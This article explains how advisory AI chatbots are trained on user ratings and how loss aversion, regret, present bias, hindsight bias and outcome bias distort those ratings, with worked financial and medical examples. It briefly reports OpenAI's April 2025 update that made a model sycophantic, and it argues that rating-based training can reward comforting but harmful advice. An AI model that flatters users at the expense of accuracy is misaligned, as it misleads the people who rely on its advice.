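# Training advisory AI on user satisfaction when regret changes over time

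## How advisory assistants are trained and when their advice is judged

An advisory assistant is an AI chatbot that people consult about decisions such as whether to sell a falling investment, see a doctor about a symptom or take a job offer. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fill this role alongside specialised products. Companies train these systems partly on users' reactions, which users mostly give straight after reading an answer. The consequences of the advice arrive later, sometimes by years. By then, users know how things turned out, may regret the choice, and remember the conversation imperfectly. A company that trains on satisfaction has to choose when to measure it, because the same advice can score well on one date and badly on another.

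In February 2026, 49% of US adults used AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), up from 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. A poll by the health policy research organisation KFF, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that a similar share of adults, 32%, had used chatbots for health information in the past year.

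Estimates of how many people use AI for financial questions are much further apart. In Gallup's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, Kemp reports that 18% of US adults who sought financial guidance in the past year used AI for it. Three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so this is roughly 13 or 14% of all adults. The personal finance company NerdWallet found that 26% of Americans had at some point asked a chatbot a personal finance question. *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026), a survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 countries by the consultancy EY, found that 49% had used AI to support savings and investment decisions within six months. Gallup's figure is the closest to measuring advice in the ordinary sense, since NerdWallet's includes people who asked only a quick factual question.

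Career advice is harder to count, and the figure here covers only Claude users. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot and kept about 639,000 from distinct users. In roughly 6% of those, people asked what they themselves should do. Health made up 27% of these requests, careers 26% and personal finance 11%, so about one conversation in sixty was a request for career guidance.

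Users' opinions of advice depend on what a survey asks them to judge. In a survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, only 5% of health users called the information unhelpful. Among people who had acted on a chatbot's financial advice, 29% told NerdWallet that it had hurt their finances, and 39% that it had helped. The health users were judging the information itself, while the NerdWallet respondents were judging what happened after they used it. The surveys also differ in topic and sample, so the gap between 5% and 29% doesn't by itself measure the effect of what users were asked to judge.

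### The dates of one piece of advice

A hypothetical client has $200,000 in a stock fund and hopes to retire in six years. The market falls by 20%, her fund drops to $160,000, and she asks an assistant whether to sell. It tells her selling is a sensible way to protect what is left. She sells, and over the following months the market returns to its previous level.

| Date | What happens | What there is to measure |
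|---|---|---|
| 3 March | She asks and the assistant answers | The advice, and the facts available that day |
| 3 March, a minute later | She gives the answer five stars | Immediate rating |
| 5 March | She sells at $160,000 | Decision |
| March to November | The fund recovers without her | Outcome |
| November | The app asks her to score the March advice again, and she gives it two stars | Delayed rating |

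An *immediate rating* is the score a user gives advice during or just after the conversation, before acting on it or seeing results. A *delayed rating* is the score the same user gives the same advice after acting on it or learning how things went. *True utility* is how well the advice served the user's goals over the whole period it affected, regardless of either rating. For this client, that period runs well past November and into her retirement.

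Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, write true utility as a sum:

U = Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), for t from k to k + N

The conversation ends at moment k, and N is long enough for the consequences to arrive. At each later moment t, r measures how good things are for the person, given the state of the world s, the person's action a, and what the person cares about, θ. The factor γ can give later moments less weight. The formula contains no ratings. A user who rates the advice on the first day can at best report a forecast of U, which the conversation itself helped to form.

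The sum for any single person also depends partly on luck, because only one of many possible futures happens. Liang and colleagues therefore average U over the futures that could follow. For the client, those are the markets that might have come after 5 March, including the recovery.

Their experiment runs through the same dates in a single online task. Participants shopped for a product whose features they could not see, asked a chatbot about it, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. The decision came just before the first rating here, but the outcome was still unknown at that point. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, everyone rated the service a second time, and buyers chose to keep the item or return it. True utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an item that failed the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable item divided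 by the price paid. Someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable item cost $400 scored 0.8. The design isolates the effect of learning a fact, but it leaves out the months of living with a choice, when memory and regret have most of their effect.

### From ratings to a trained model

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, means adjusting a model so that it produces answers people rate highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses. Then they give it prompts, score its answers, and update it to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, repeating this last stage many times.

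People cannot score answers as fast as training produces them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a run at Meta that took roughly 10,000 steps, with 128 examples in each. For each example, the best of four candidate answers was picked, which comes to millions of answers in total. Developers therefore train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict human ratings, and use its predictions as the training reward.

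When the human data consist of choices between two answers, A and B, a common recipe gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Developers can then score any answer, including those no person has read.

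Single reactions can be used in a similar way. Han and colleagues used the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. They built a dataset of a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so they raised the share in the training data to 10%. They then trained a model on this data to estimate the chance that a reply would receive a heart. The final training combined this model's score, weighted 0.1 or 0.3, with a helpfulness score weighted 0.7 and a safety score weighted 0.3, both based on paid annotators' judgements. A penalty also kept the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point.

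A reward model trained on hearts that users gave on the day of the conversation predicts how people feel that day, and more data does not change this. If a user reads a good answer and closes the app to act on it without giving a heart, the answer is labeled 0. Paid annotators are even further from the outcome, because they judge advice they will never follow.

### What a company can collect

Thumbs and hearts are easy to collect and read, but few people give them, and those who do are not a random sample. Han and colleagues found that hearts were concentrated in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often gave them as a warm way to end a chat. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its reward signals in an April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning too ready to agree with users and please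 them at the expense of accuracy.

Asking users to pick the better of two answers shown side by side avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently. But their choices show only which answer looked better, and both may have been poor advice. Companies also collect such choices in A/B tests, which give different versions of a model to randomly chosen groups of users.

A company can use surveys to ask users about accuracy, trust or clarity separately. It can also send them at any time, so they are the obvious way to get a delayed rating. But answering takes time, and many users will not do it.

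*Retention* is whether, and how soon, a user comes back or stays enrolled, and measuring it needs no effort from anyone. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. In the same post, OpenAI promises better measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether someone liked an answer in the moment. In Meta's data, a user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and the second week comes long before anyone can judge how advice about retirement turned out.

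Advice is meant to improve real outcomes, such as an account balance, the course of an illness, or whether someone keeps a job. A chatbot company seldom sees these outcomes. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts do not show how people acted on Claude's guidance, and suggests interviewing them afterwards. A company that also holds the client's investments, or a hospital with its patients' records, is better placed to see them.

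### Three meanings of regret

In everyday use, regret is an emotion. *Experienced regret* is what a person feels after comparing what happened with what might have happened, as when the client looks at the $200,000 she would have had. *Anticipated regret* is the regret a person expects to feel if a choice goes badly, and it can influence the choice. On 3 March, the client may have sold partly because she could picture blaming herself if she held on and the market fell further.

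Researchers also use the word "regret" for a measurement. Some ask people in a questionnaire whether they would make the same choice again. Liang and colleagues instead measured behaviour, defining the regret rate as the share of buyers who returned the item. Measures like these can fail to match what people feel. A buyer may return a television without feeling any regret, and a patient may deeply regret an operation but still answer that it was the right decision.

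In machine learning, regret is a shortfall with no feeling in it. It is the total reward that the best available policy would have earned, minus the total that the system's actual choices earned:

Regret after T rounds = Σ (reward of the best policy − reward obtained), for rounds 1 to T

If the best policy for advising frightened investors would bring 100 clients an average benefit of 5 units each, and an assistant's advice brings them an average of 4, its regret is 100 units, even if every client is delighted. An assistant that follows the best policy has an expected regret of zero, even though some of its clients will be unlucky and sorry. From here on, "regret" means the emotion or the attempt to measure it in people.

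### Learning and distortion

The client's score fell from five stars to two, perhaps partly because of what she has learned since March. She may have found out that the assistant should have asked when she needed the money, or that it misstated the tax on the sale. A careful adviser could have known both things at the time, and both bear on whether the advice was good. She may also have learned about herself, for instance that she sleeps no better holding cash than holding shares.

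Some of it may be luck. If the market had fallen another 20%, the fund would have been worth $128,000, and the same advice would have looked wise. Mood and memory may also affect her November rating. She may answer the survey on a day when the headlines report record share prices, or remember the assistant's suggestion to sell as a firm instruction. She may also believe that she saw the recovery coming, an error that psychologists call hindsight bias. If her ranking of selling and holding changes between two dates although she has learned nothing relevant, this is *time inconsistency*. The March rating may be distorted too, because she was frightened when she gave it and the answer promised relief.

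Luck and learning are hard to separate because an outcome carries some information about the advice. Suppose that half of all assistants advise well on selling and half advise badly, and that clients end up worse off after 45% of the good recommendations and 55% of the bad ones. A client who ends up worse off should then raise her estimate that she had a bad assistant from 50% to 55%. Lowering her rating by three stars is far too large a response to that change. If 55 of 100 clients of one assistant end up worse off, the estimate rises to about 88%, which is worth acting on. But this holds only if the cases are independent. A hundred clients who sold in the same crash all missed the same recovery, so their angry ratings may contain little more evidence than one.

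*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a rare study of people revising their ratings of real chatbot answers. For two weeks, a browser extension prompted eight participants to rate answers after conversations on certain topics, and to rate them again when a related email arrived. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those (p = .045). The evidence is weaker than these counts make it look. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, yet the p-value was .068, which is possible only if the test treated a handful of people, rather than each rating, as the unit. Most of the conversations were also about homework, and participants may not have acted on an answer or seen a result by the time the related email arrived.

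The participants' reasons are more useful here than the averages. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had assured colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague, and confirmed elsewhere, that the policy no longer applied. The participant then lowered the rating, plainly because of what they had learned. Another read several papers after discussing a school project and raised the scores for accuracy and relevance, so learning can also improve ratings. A third had no new facts about any particular answer but grew warier of the chatbot's affirming tone because the repeated survey questions had drawn attention to it. That change might be a correction of earlier credulity or a side effect of the repeated questions, and it is impossible to tell which from the two scores alone.

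## What shapes a rating given before the outcome is known

When the client gave the March answer five stars, she couldn't know what the market would do next. Her rating could reflect her expectation that selling would protect her retirement, the calm she felt after reading the answer, and her wish to avoid regret. A star rating combines these into one number, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

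The hearts that Han and colleagues studied, which users often gave as a warm way to end a chat, probably reflected how users felt at the time more than how they expected things to turn out. Forecasts are more useful for predicting true utility, but they include guesses about future feelings, which can be wrong. *Moderating Loss Aversion* (Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) reviews explanations for people's dislike of losses, including the proposal that people overestimate how much a loss will affect their feelings. If that is right, a user can sincerely overrate advice that protects her from a loss she would have got over quickly.

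The main theories of how people weigh losses, regret and delay describe choices, and researchers have mostly tested them on choices. Applying them to ratings requires assuming that users rate advice higher when the option it recommends looks better to them at that moment. This is plausible, but users have less reason to be careful when rating than when choosing, because a careless rating doesn't harm them as a bad choice does.

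### Losses and gains

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) proposed that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they own today, and not as final amounts of wealth. A common version of their value function is

v(x) = x^α, if x is zero or a gain

v(x) = −λ · (−x)^α, if x is a loss

The exponent α is usually below 1, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The number λ measures *loss aversion*, or how much more a person weighs a loss than an equal gain, so a λ of 2 means losses count double. If λ is below 1, the person weighs gains more than losses, which researchers call loss tolerance or gain-seeking.

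Suppose an adviser recommends an investment with an even chance of gaining 150 or losing 100. Its average return is ½ × 150 − ½ × 100 = +25. For someone with λ = 2 (and α = 1, to keep the sums simple), it is worth ½ × 150 − ½ × 2 × 100 = −25. She should dislike the recommendation, although following many like it would make her richer. The investment's value to her is negative only if λ is above 1.5, so the prediction depends on how loss-averse people are.

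The best-known estimate of loss aversion, 2.25, is the median from a 1992 experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students about bets without real money. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. At that mean, the investment is worth about −23. But a few very high estimates raise the average. The median of the raw estimates was 1.69, according to the working paper, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021). An earlier meta-analysis by Walasek and colleagues used only experiments on bets mixing gains and losses for which the original data were available. It fitted the same model to all of them and arrived at 1.31. At that figure, the investment is worth +9.5, and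 the client should welcome the advice.

Prospect theory also holds that people weight probabilities unevenly. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that people respond too weakly to most changes in probability. In one common form of the weighting function, the paper's averages imply that raising the chance of a good result from 50% to 60% adds about 7 percentage points to the weight people give it, while raising it from 90% to certainty adds about 19. Users are therefore likely to give an assistant too much credit for promising a sure result instead of a very likely one, and too little for distinguishing a 30% risk from a 40% risk. The estimates also varied with how researchers presented the choices, so the layout of an answer may affect its rating too.

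### How general is loss aversion?

Averages over studies can hide large differences between people. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. A risk-neutral person who weighs losses and gains equally should refuse, yet 60% accepted, compared with only 28% of a sample of Pittsburgh students. Economists asked to predict the results were nearly right about the students but expected just 30% of the general population to accept. A general taste for gambling doesn't explain the higher acceptance rate, because when no loss was possible, only 39% of the representative sample preferred an even chance of $15 to a sure $5.90. Over longer sets of questions, about half of the US population was loss-tolerant.

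This is hard to reconcile with an average near 2. The bets offered in earlier studies may explain the difference better than the heavy use of students, which Chapman and colleagues point to. An experimenter can detect strong loss tolerance only by offering bets that lose money on average, and many studies offered few or none. One earlier study of a general population used 56 lotteries, none of which lost money on average. University populations do make up about half of the studies in the larger meta-analysis, but Brown and colleagues found that most features of the studies, including who took part, had little to do with the size of the estimates.

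Mrkva and colleagues defend the older view with five samples totalling 17,720 people, including more than 3,000 millionaires. In their first study, 360 European car buyers could accept or refuse 50-50 bets to win €6 or lose between €2 and €7. People at every level of knowledge and experience were loss-averse on average, though knowledgeable people were less so and older people more. Including millionaires answers the complaint that what looks like loss aversion in experiments is just sensible caution by poor students. The car buyers' bets provide weaker evidence against widespread loss tolerance, since only the bet with a €7 loss lost money on average.

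Other critics, Gal and Rucker (2017), reviewed the evidence in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* and concluded that losses are, on balance, no more influential than gains. Part of their argument concerns experiments in which people who have just received a mug demand more to give it up than others will pay for one. The usual explanation is that the owners see selling as a loss. Gal got the same result when he ran a version as a student, but he told Undark (*Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*, 2021) that most participants didn't seem to care much about the mugs. He suspected that owners kept their mugs and non-owners kept their money because doing nothing was easier.

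Inertia can also explain why people refuse a bet, since refusing leaves everything as it was. It explains the effect of experience less well. Mrkva and colleagues argue that long experience with a product should strengthen attachment to the status quo, and so increase apparent loss aversion, but they found that experience reduced it.

The evidence suggests that loss aversion is common, but not that every user has the same degree of it. Most of the bets were also tiny compared with a retirement fund, and some researchers find that loss aversion weakens or reverses when little is at stake. Because people differ in loss aversion, cautious advice should earn high scores from some and low scores from others, so its average rating depends on who rates it. The people most pleased by bold advice may also be the most exposed to harm from it. In the surveys by Chapman and colleagues, loss-tolerant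 people held more of their assets in stocks, gambled more, had fewer financial assets and reported more recent financial shocks.

### The reference point can reverse the prediction

A user with a known λ may like advice to hold or advice to sell, depending on what she counts as a loss. On 3 March the client's fund is worth $160,000, down from $200,000. Suppose that if she holds, the fund is equally likely to return to $200,000 or fall to $128,000. Holding is then worth $164,000 on average, $4,000 more than selling.

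If she takes today's $160,000 as her reference point, selling is worth 0. Holding gives her an even chance of gaining 40 or losing 32, in thousands of dollars. With λ = 2, that is worth ½ × 40 − ½ × 2 × 32 = −12, so she should prefer advice to sell. If she still thinks of the fund as $200,000, selling is a certain loss of 40, which is worth −80. Holding gives her an even chance of losing nothing or losing 72, which is worth −72, so she should prefer advice to hold.

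The wording of an answer can change which of the two reference points she uses. The assistant told her that selling would protect what was left, which directs attention to the $160,000. If it had said that selling meant giving up her chance to recover $40,000, it would have directed attention to the $200,000. How often she checks the account also matters, because she sees more losses when she checks often. This is the starting point of what economists call myopic loss aversion.

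People may also measure gains and losses against what they expected to have. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, tested this with 500 people who chose how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a row. Otherwise they would get a fixed sum however much they worked. In one condition that sum was very likely to be $20, and in the other very likely to be nothing. A row paid the same in both conditions, so if expectations didn't matter, people should have chosen to do the same amount of work. Loss-averse people who expect $20 should work more, to avoid falling far short of it.

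The more loss-averse participants were, the more the change in expectations tended to increase the amount of work they were willing to do. A second experiment, in which 1,024 people could exchange one item for another, showed a similar pattern. About three-quarters of participants in each study were loss-averse and one-quarter gain-seeking. In theory, the gain-seekers should have reacted the opposite way, but they clearly did so in only one study. Expectations therefore seem to shift reference points, but they don't explain everything people did.

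For advice, this implies that optimism raises the immediate rating but lowers later ones. Suppose an assistant tells the client to hold because her fund should be back at $200,000 by November, and it reaches $190,000. She has gained $30,000 since March but is $10,000 short of the forecast, which feels like $20,000 if losses count double. A cautious forecast of $180,000 would have pleased her less in March, but the result would have pleasantly surprised her. No experiment described here tested this with ratings of advice.

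### Regret that has not happened yet

Prospect theory compares a result with a reference point. Regret theory compares it with what another choice would have brought. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published the theory in 1982, and David Bell developed a similar idea the same year in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*. In its simplest form, the value of choosing A over B in a given state of the world is

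u(a) + R(u(a) − u(b))

Here a is the result the person gets, b is the result she gave up, and u is the ordinary utility of each. R is zero when a and b are equally good, negative when b is better, and positive when b is worse. A person choosing in advance averages this over everything that might happen, which is how *anticipated regret* enters the decision.

If regret is proportional to the gap between the two results, and the user will always learn both, regret changes how strongly she prefers an option but not which one she prefers. Loomes and Sugden therefore assume that regret grows more than proportionally with the gap. In Bell's version, people may accept a lower financial return to avoid regret. He also thought that a theory of good advice might need to include this wish, so a high rating for a choice that spares regret is not necessarily a mistake.

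Regret also depends on what a person will find out. Suppose a bold option yields 100 or 0 and a safer one yields 60 or 40, each with equal chances and independently of the other. Both average 50. Assume that the person always learns the result of her choice, that each unit of known shortfall causes half a unit of regret, and that being ahead brings no extra pleasure.

| What she will learn about the rejected option | Value of the bold option | Value of the safer option |
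|---|---|---|
| Nothing, whichever she chooses | 50 | 50 |
| The bold result, if she plays safe, but never the safer one | 50 | 37.5 |
| The safer result, if she is bold, but never the bold one | 37.5 | 50 |
| The rejected result in every case | 37.5 | 37.5 |

In the second row, if she chooses the safe option, half the time she sees that the bold option would have paid 100 while she got 60 or 40. Her average shortfall in those cases is 50, so at half a unit of regret per unit of shortfall, her expected regret is 12.5. Choosing the bold option avoids this regret because she will never see what the safe option would have paid. In the third row, the same calculation favours the safe option.

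Marcel Zeelenberg and three colleagues tested how anticipated regret affects choices in *Consequences of regret aversion* (1996). Participants chose between a riskier and a safer gamble of roughly equal appeal, knowing they would see the result of the one they chose. Some also expected to see the riskier gamble's result whatever they chose, while others expected to see the safer gamble's. People tended to choose the gamble whose result they would see anyway, because they would then not see the other's. Anticipated regret made some people bolder and others more cautious. Zeelenberg's later review, *Anticipated regret, expected feedback and behavioral decision making*, describes similar effects in consumer decisions.

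Regret theory as a whole has done less well than its prediction about expected feedback. Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017), in *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, measured how much people would give up to avoid regret, and confirmed that most were averse to it. But participants' attitudes to risk didn't match the theory's predictions. The effect of expected feedback is therefore a safer basis for predicting ratings than the theory's exact formula.

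Someone who turns down a job at a small company will rarely learn how she would have done there. If she accepts and it goes badly, she has a good idea of what her old job would have paid. Fear of regret should therefore make advice to stay put more welcome. The price of a listed share stays visible after a sale, so selling doesn't protect the owner from learning what she gave up. If an app starts showing users the current value of funds they have sold, ratings of advice to sell should fall even if the advice stays the same.

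A user may also anticipate less regret if she can place some of the blame on the assistant. Zeelenberg and co-authors distinguish regret, which usually involves imagining a different choice, from disappointment, which usually involves imagining a better result from the same choice. A user who receives a firm recommendation may expect to blame herself less if things go wrong. She may therefore rate it above a balanced answer that leaves the decision to her, even when the balanced answer describes the uncertainty more honestly. This is an inference from the theory, and it would be easy to test.

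### Wanting the benefit now

Present bias is the tendency to give the present extra weight over every later date. In the version that David Laibson made standard in economics in 1997, a person at time t values a stream of good and bad moments as

Uₜ = uₜ + β · (δ · uₜ₊₁ + δ² · uₜ₊₂ + δ³ · uₜ₊₃ + …)

The factor δ discounts each further period at a steady rate, and the factor β, when it is below 1, lowers the weight of everything that isn't happening now. Without β, the relative weight of two dates depends only on the time between them, so a plan that looks best today will still look best when its date arrives, unless new information arrives. A β below 1 produces time inconsistency, meaning that the user's ranking can change without any new information, because the relative weight of two dates changes when the earlier one becomes the present.

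Suppose the client would benefit from cutting her spending. She loses 6 units of comfort in the month she makes the cut and gains 10 units later. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, starting today is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 to her, so she refuses. Starting next month is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = +2, so she agrees. When next month comes, starting is again worth −1, and she puts it off.

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin distinguished people by whether they foresee this. A naive person believes she will follow her plan, while a sophisticated person knows she will want to put it off, so they should rate the same advice differently. Suppose the assistant could also recommend an automatic transfer that starts next month, can't be cancelled, and takes half a unit of effort to set up today.

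| Advice | Value today if she is naive | Value today if she is sophisticated | Benefit she eventually gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut spending today | −1 | −1 | 0, because she doesn't do it |
| Cut spending from next month | +2 | 0 | 0, because she puts it off |
| Set up the automatic transfer | +1.5 | +1.5 | +3.5 |

The last column weights present and future equally. The naive client gives her best score to a plan she will never carry out. The sophisticated client prefers the transfer, which is also the only advice that works. Ratings are therefore a better guide when users understand their own habits. *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives reason to doubt that they do. Participants agreed to do fewer tedious tasks when they had to start at once than when the work was for a later date, and they largely failed to predict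 this.

An answer can also help or hurt a user as soon as she reads it. If a reassuring reply brings 3 units of relief today and 5 units of harm later, a user who gives later outcomes half weight (β = 0.5) values it at 3 − 2.5 = +0.5, although she loses 2 units overall. Present bias therefore predicts high scores for comforting answers, even from users who suspect the comfort will harm them later. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 is consistent with this prediction but doesn't establish it, since users may simply have believed the flattery.

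### Why one rating supports several explanations

For the client in March, these influences pull in different directions.

| Influence | Advice that should score higher |
|---|---|
| Loss aversion, counting from $160,000 | Sell |
| Loss aversion, counting from $200,000 | Hold |
| Inertia | Hold |
| Anticipated regret, with prices she will see either way | Hold, because missing a gain of 40 would be worse than suffering a loss of 32 |
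| Present bias | Sell, for the relief today |

Her five stars for advice to sell could reflect loss aversion from the lower reference point, present bias, or a reasonable forecast that she couldn't afford a further fall. More ratings of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. Some developers have built prospect theory's value function into training, as in Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, but they also had to decide where gains end and losses begin.

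Experiments could better isolate each influence by changing one at a time. A company could give two random groups of users the same recommendation and facts, but describe the fund to one group as $160,000 still safe and to the other as $40,000 down. Because the advice would be the same, the wording would explain any difference in scores. The company could test anticipated regret by telling only one group that the app will keep reporting the fund's value after a sale. To test present bias, it could compare ratings of a plan that starts today with ratings of the same plan starting next month, then check who carried it out.

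## How the outcome changes the judgement of advice

By November the client knows that the market recovered while she was out of it, so in one respect her delayed rating is better evidence about the March advice than her immediate one. But knowing the outcome also changes how she judges the advice.

### The result seems obvious afterwards

*Hindsight bias* is the belief, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating how the event had ended. The stated ending was different for each group, so three of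 the four were false.

In one version of the experiment, students who saw no ending put the probability of a British victory at 34%, while students who read that the British had won put it at 57%. Across six versions, stating an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. This roughly doubled the odds, and the increase was greater for endings that had seemed less likely. Reading an ending also changed which facts students thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from their defeats.

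Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. Their estimates still shifted by 9.2 points, which was not reliably less. In a related study, before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated the chances of various events. When asked weeks or months later to recall their estimates, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A client filling in a delayed survey has much the same task, because she has to recall how the market looked to her in March.

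If, as before, the fund was equally likely to return to $200,000 or fall to $128,000, selling in March cost her $4,000 on average. If hindsight doubles her estimate of the odds of recovery, she now believes the chance was two in three. Holding then seems to have been worth ⅔ × 200,000 + ⅓ × 128,000 = $176,000, and the advice to sell seems to have cost her $16,000. She can remember exactly what the assistant wrote and still think the mistake was four times as large as it was. If she judges herself the same way, she will also feel more regret than the facts in March justify.

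Doubling the odds may be too much for a typical client, because later estimates of hindsight bias are mostly modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier review of 122 studies, reported a correlation of .17, or about 0.35 standard deviations.

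Direct replications disagree more. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated, with 431 Brazilians, the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending. It found no significant difference, and a pooled effect of only 0.12 across all the comparisons. All of these replications used short accounts of events that meant little to the readers, as Fischhoff did. The size of the bias when people look back on their own savings remains uncertain.

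Asking users to ignore what has happened since is unlikely to remove the bias. Fischhoff's students couldn't do it, and his retrospective *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people has no discernible effect. He thinks having people reconstruct how things looked at the time might help. The client, for example, could reread the March conversation and that day's market news before she gives a score.

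### Judging the decision by its result

A client who correctly remembers that the chance of recovery was about even may still rate the advice lower because the recovery didn't happen. This is *outcome bias*, judging a decision by its result instead of by what was known when someone made it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told participants the probabilities in order to separate outcome bias from hindsight bias.

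In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him working. An operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students scored the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average they gave it 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Over all the matched pairs of cases in the experiment, scores averaged 0.70 points higher after a success. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether results should count. Seven said no, but those seven had also given higher scores when the outcome was good.

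Only twenty students took part, and each saw both versions of every case. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart case to 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision himself, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations.

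The replication also changes how the original should be read. Baron and Hershey's students mostly agreed that results are irrelevant to the quality of a decision. In the replication's larger sample, only 44 people thought so, and the average answer strongly favoured treating results as relevant. Even those 44 scored successes higher than failures, at 1.71 against 0.96. But most people apparently counted the result because they thought it belonged in the score, so a reminder would not change their answer. A company that asks users to rate advice should expect many of them to judge it by how things turned out.

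Those users have a case when they can't tell what the adviser knew, because results then carry some information, as Baron and Hershey accept. They designed their last experiment so that learning from a bad result would make a choice look more sensible. They asked 111 members of a class on decision-making to imagine another student choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. Each would get $20 for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one condition, the student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of red cards, than after a red one.

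Participants responded to the winnings instead, and preferred to hand future choices to the student who had reasoned worse. Among those who read that the student had lost twice, 12 became less willing to let the student choose for them again and 3 became more willing. Among those who read of two wins, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing. Aiyer and colleagues cite a similar result from finance. In a 2021 study by König-Kersting and co-authors, outcomes affected people's trust in financial agents even though chance alone determined the outcomes.

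### When averages favour the worse advice

An assistant may give the same advice to thousands of people. If their results are independent, good and bad luck will largely cancel out in the average rating, but outcome bias may still do harm, depending on how people turn results into scores.

Suppose an assistant can give bold or safe advice, and that benefits and ratings are as follows.

| Advice | Result | Chance | Delayed rating |
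|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +100 | 70% | 4.5 |
| Bold | −50 | 30% | 1.5 |
| Safe | +20 | 90% | 4 |
| Safe | −10 | 10% | 2 |

The bold advice has an average benefit of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55, and the safe advice has an average benefit of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17. But the average ratings are 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 3.6 for the bold advice and 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 for the safe advice. Training on these delayed ratings would teach the assistant to give the safe advice, which brings each client 38 units less benefit on average. Collecting more ratings would make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

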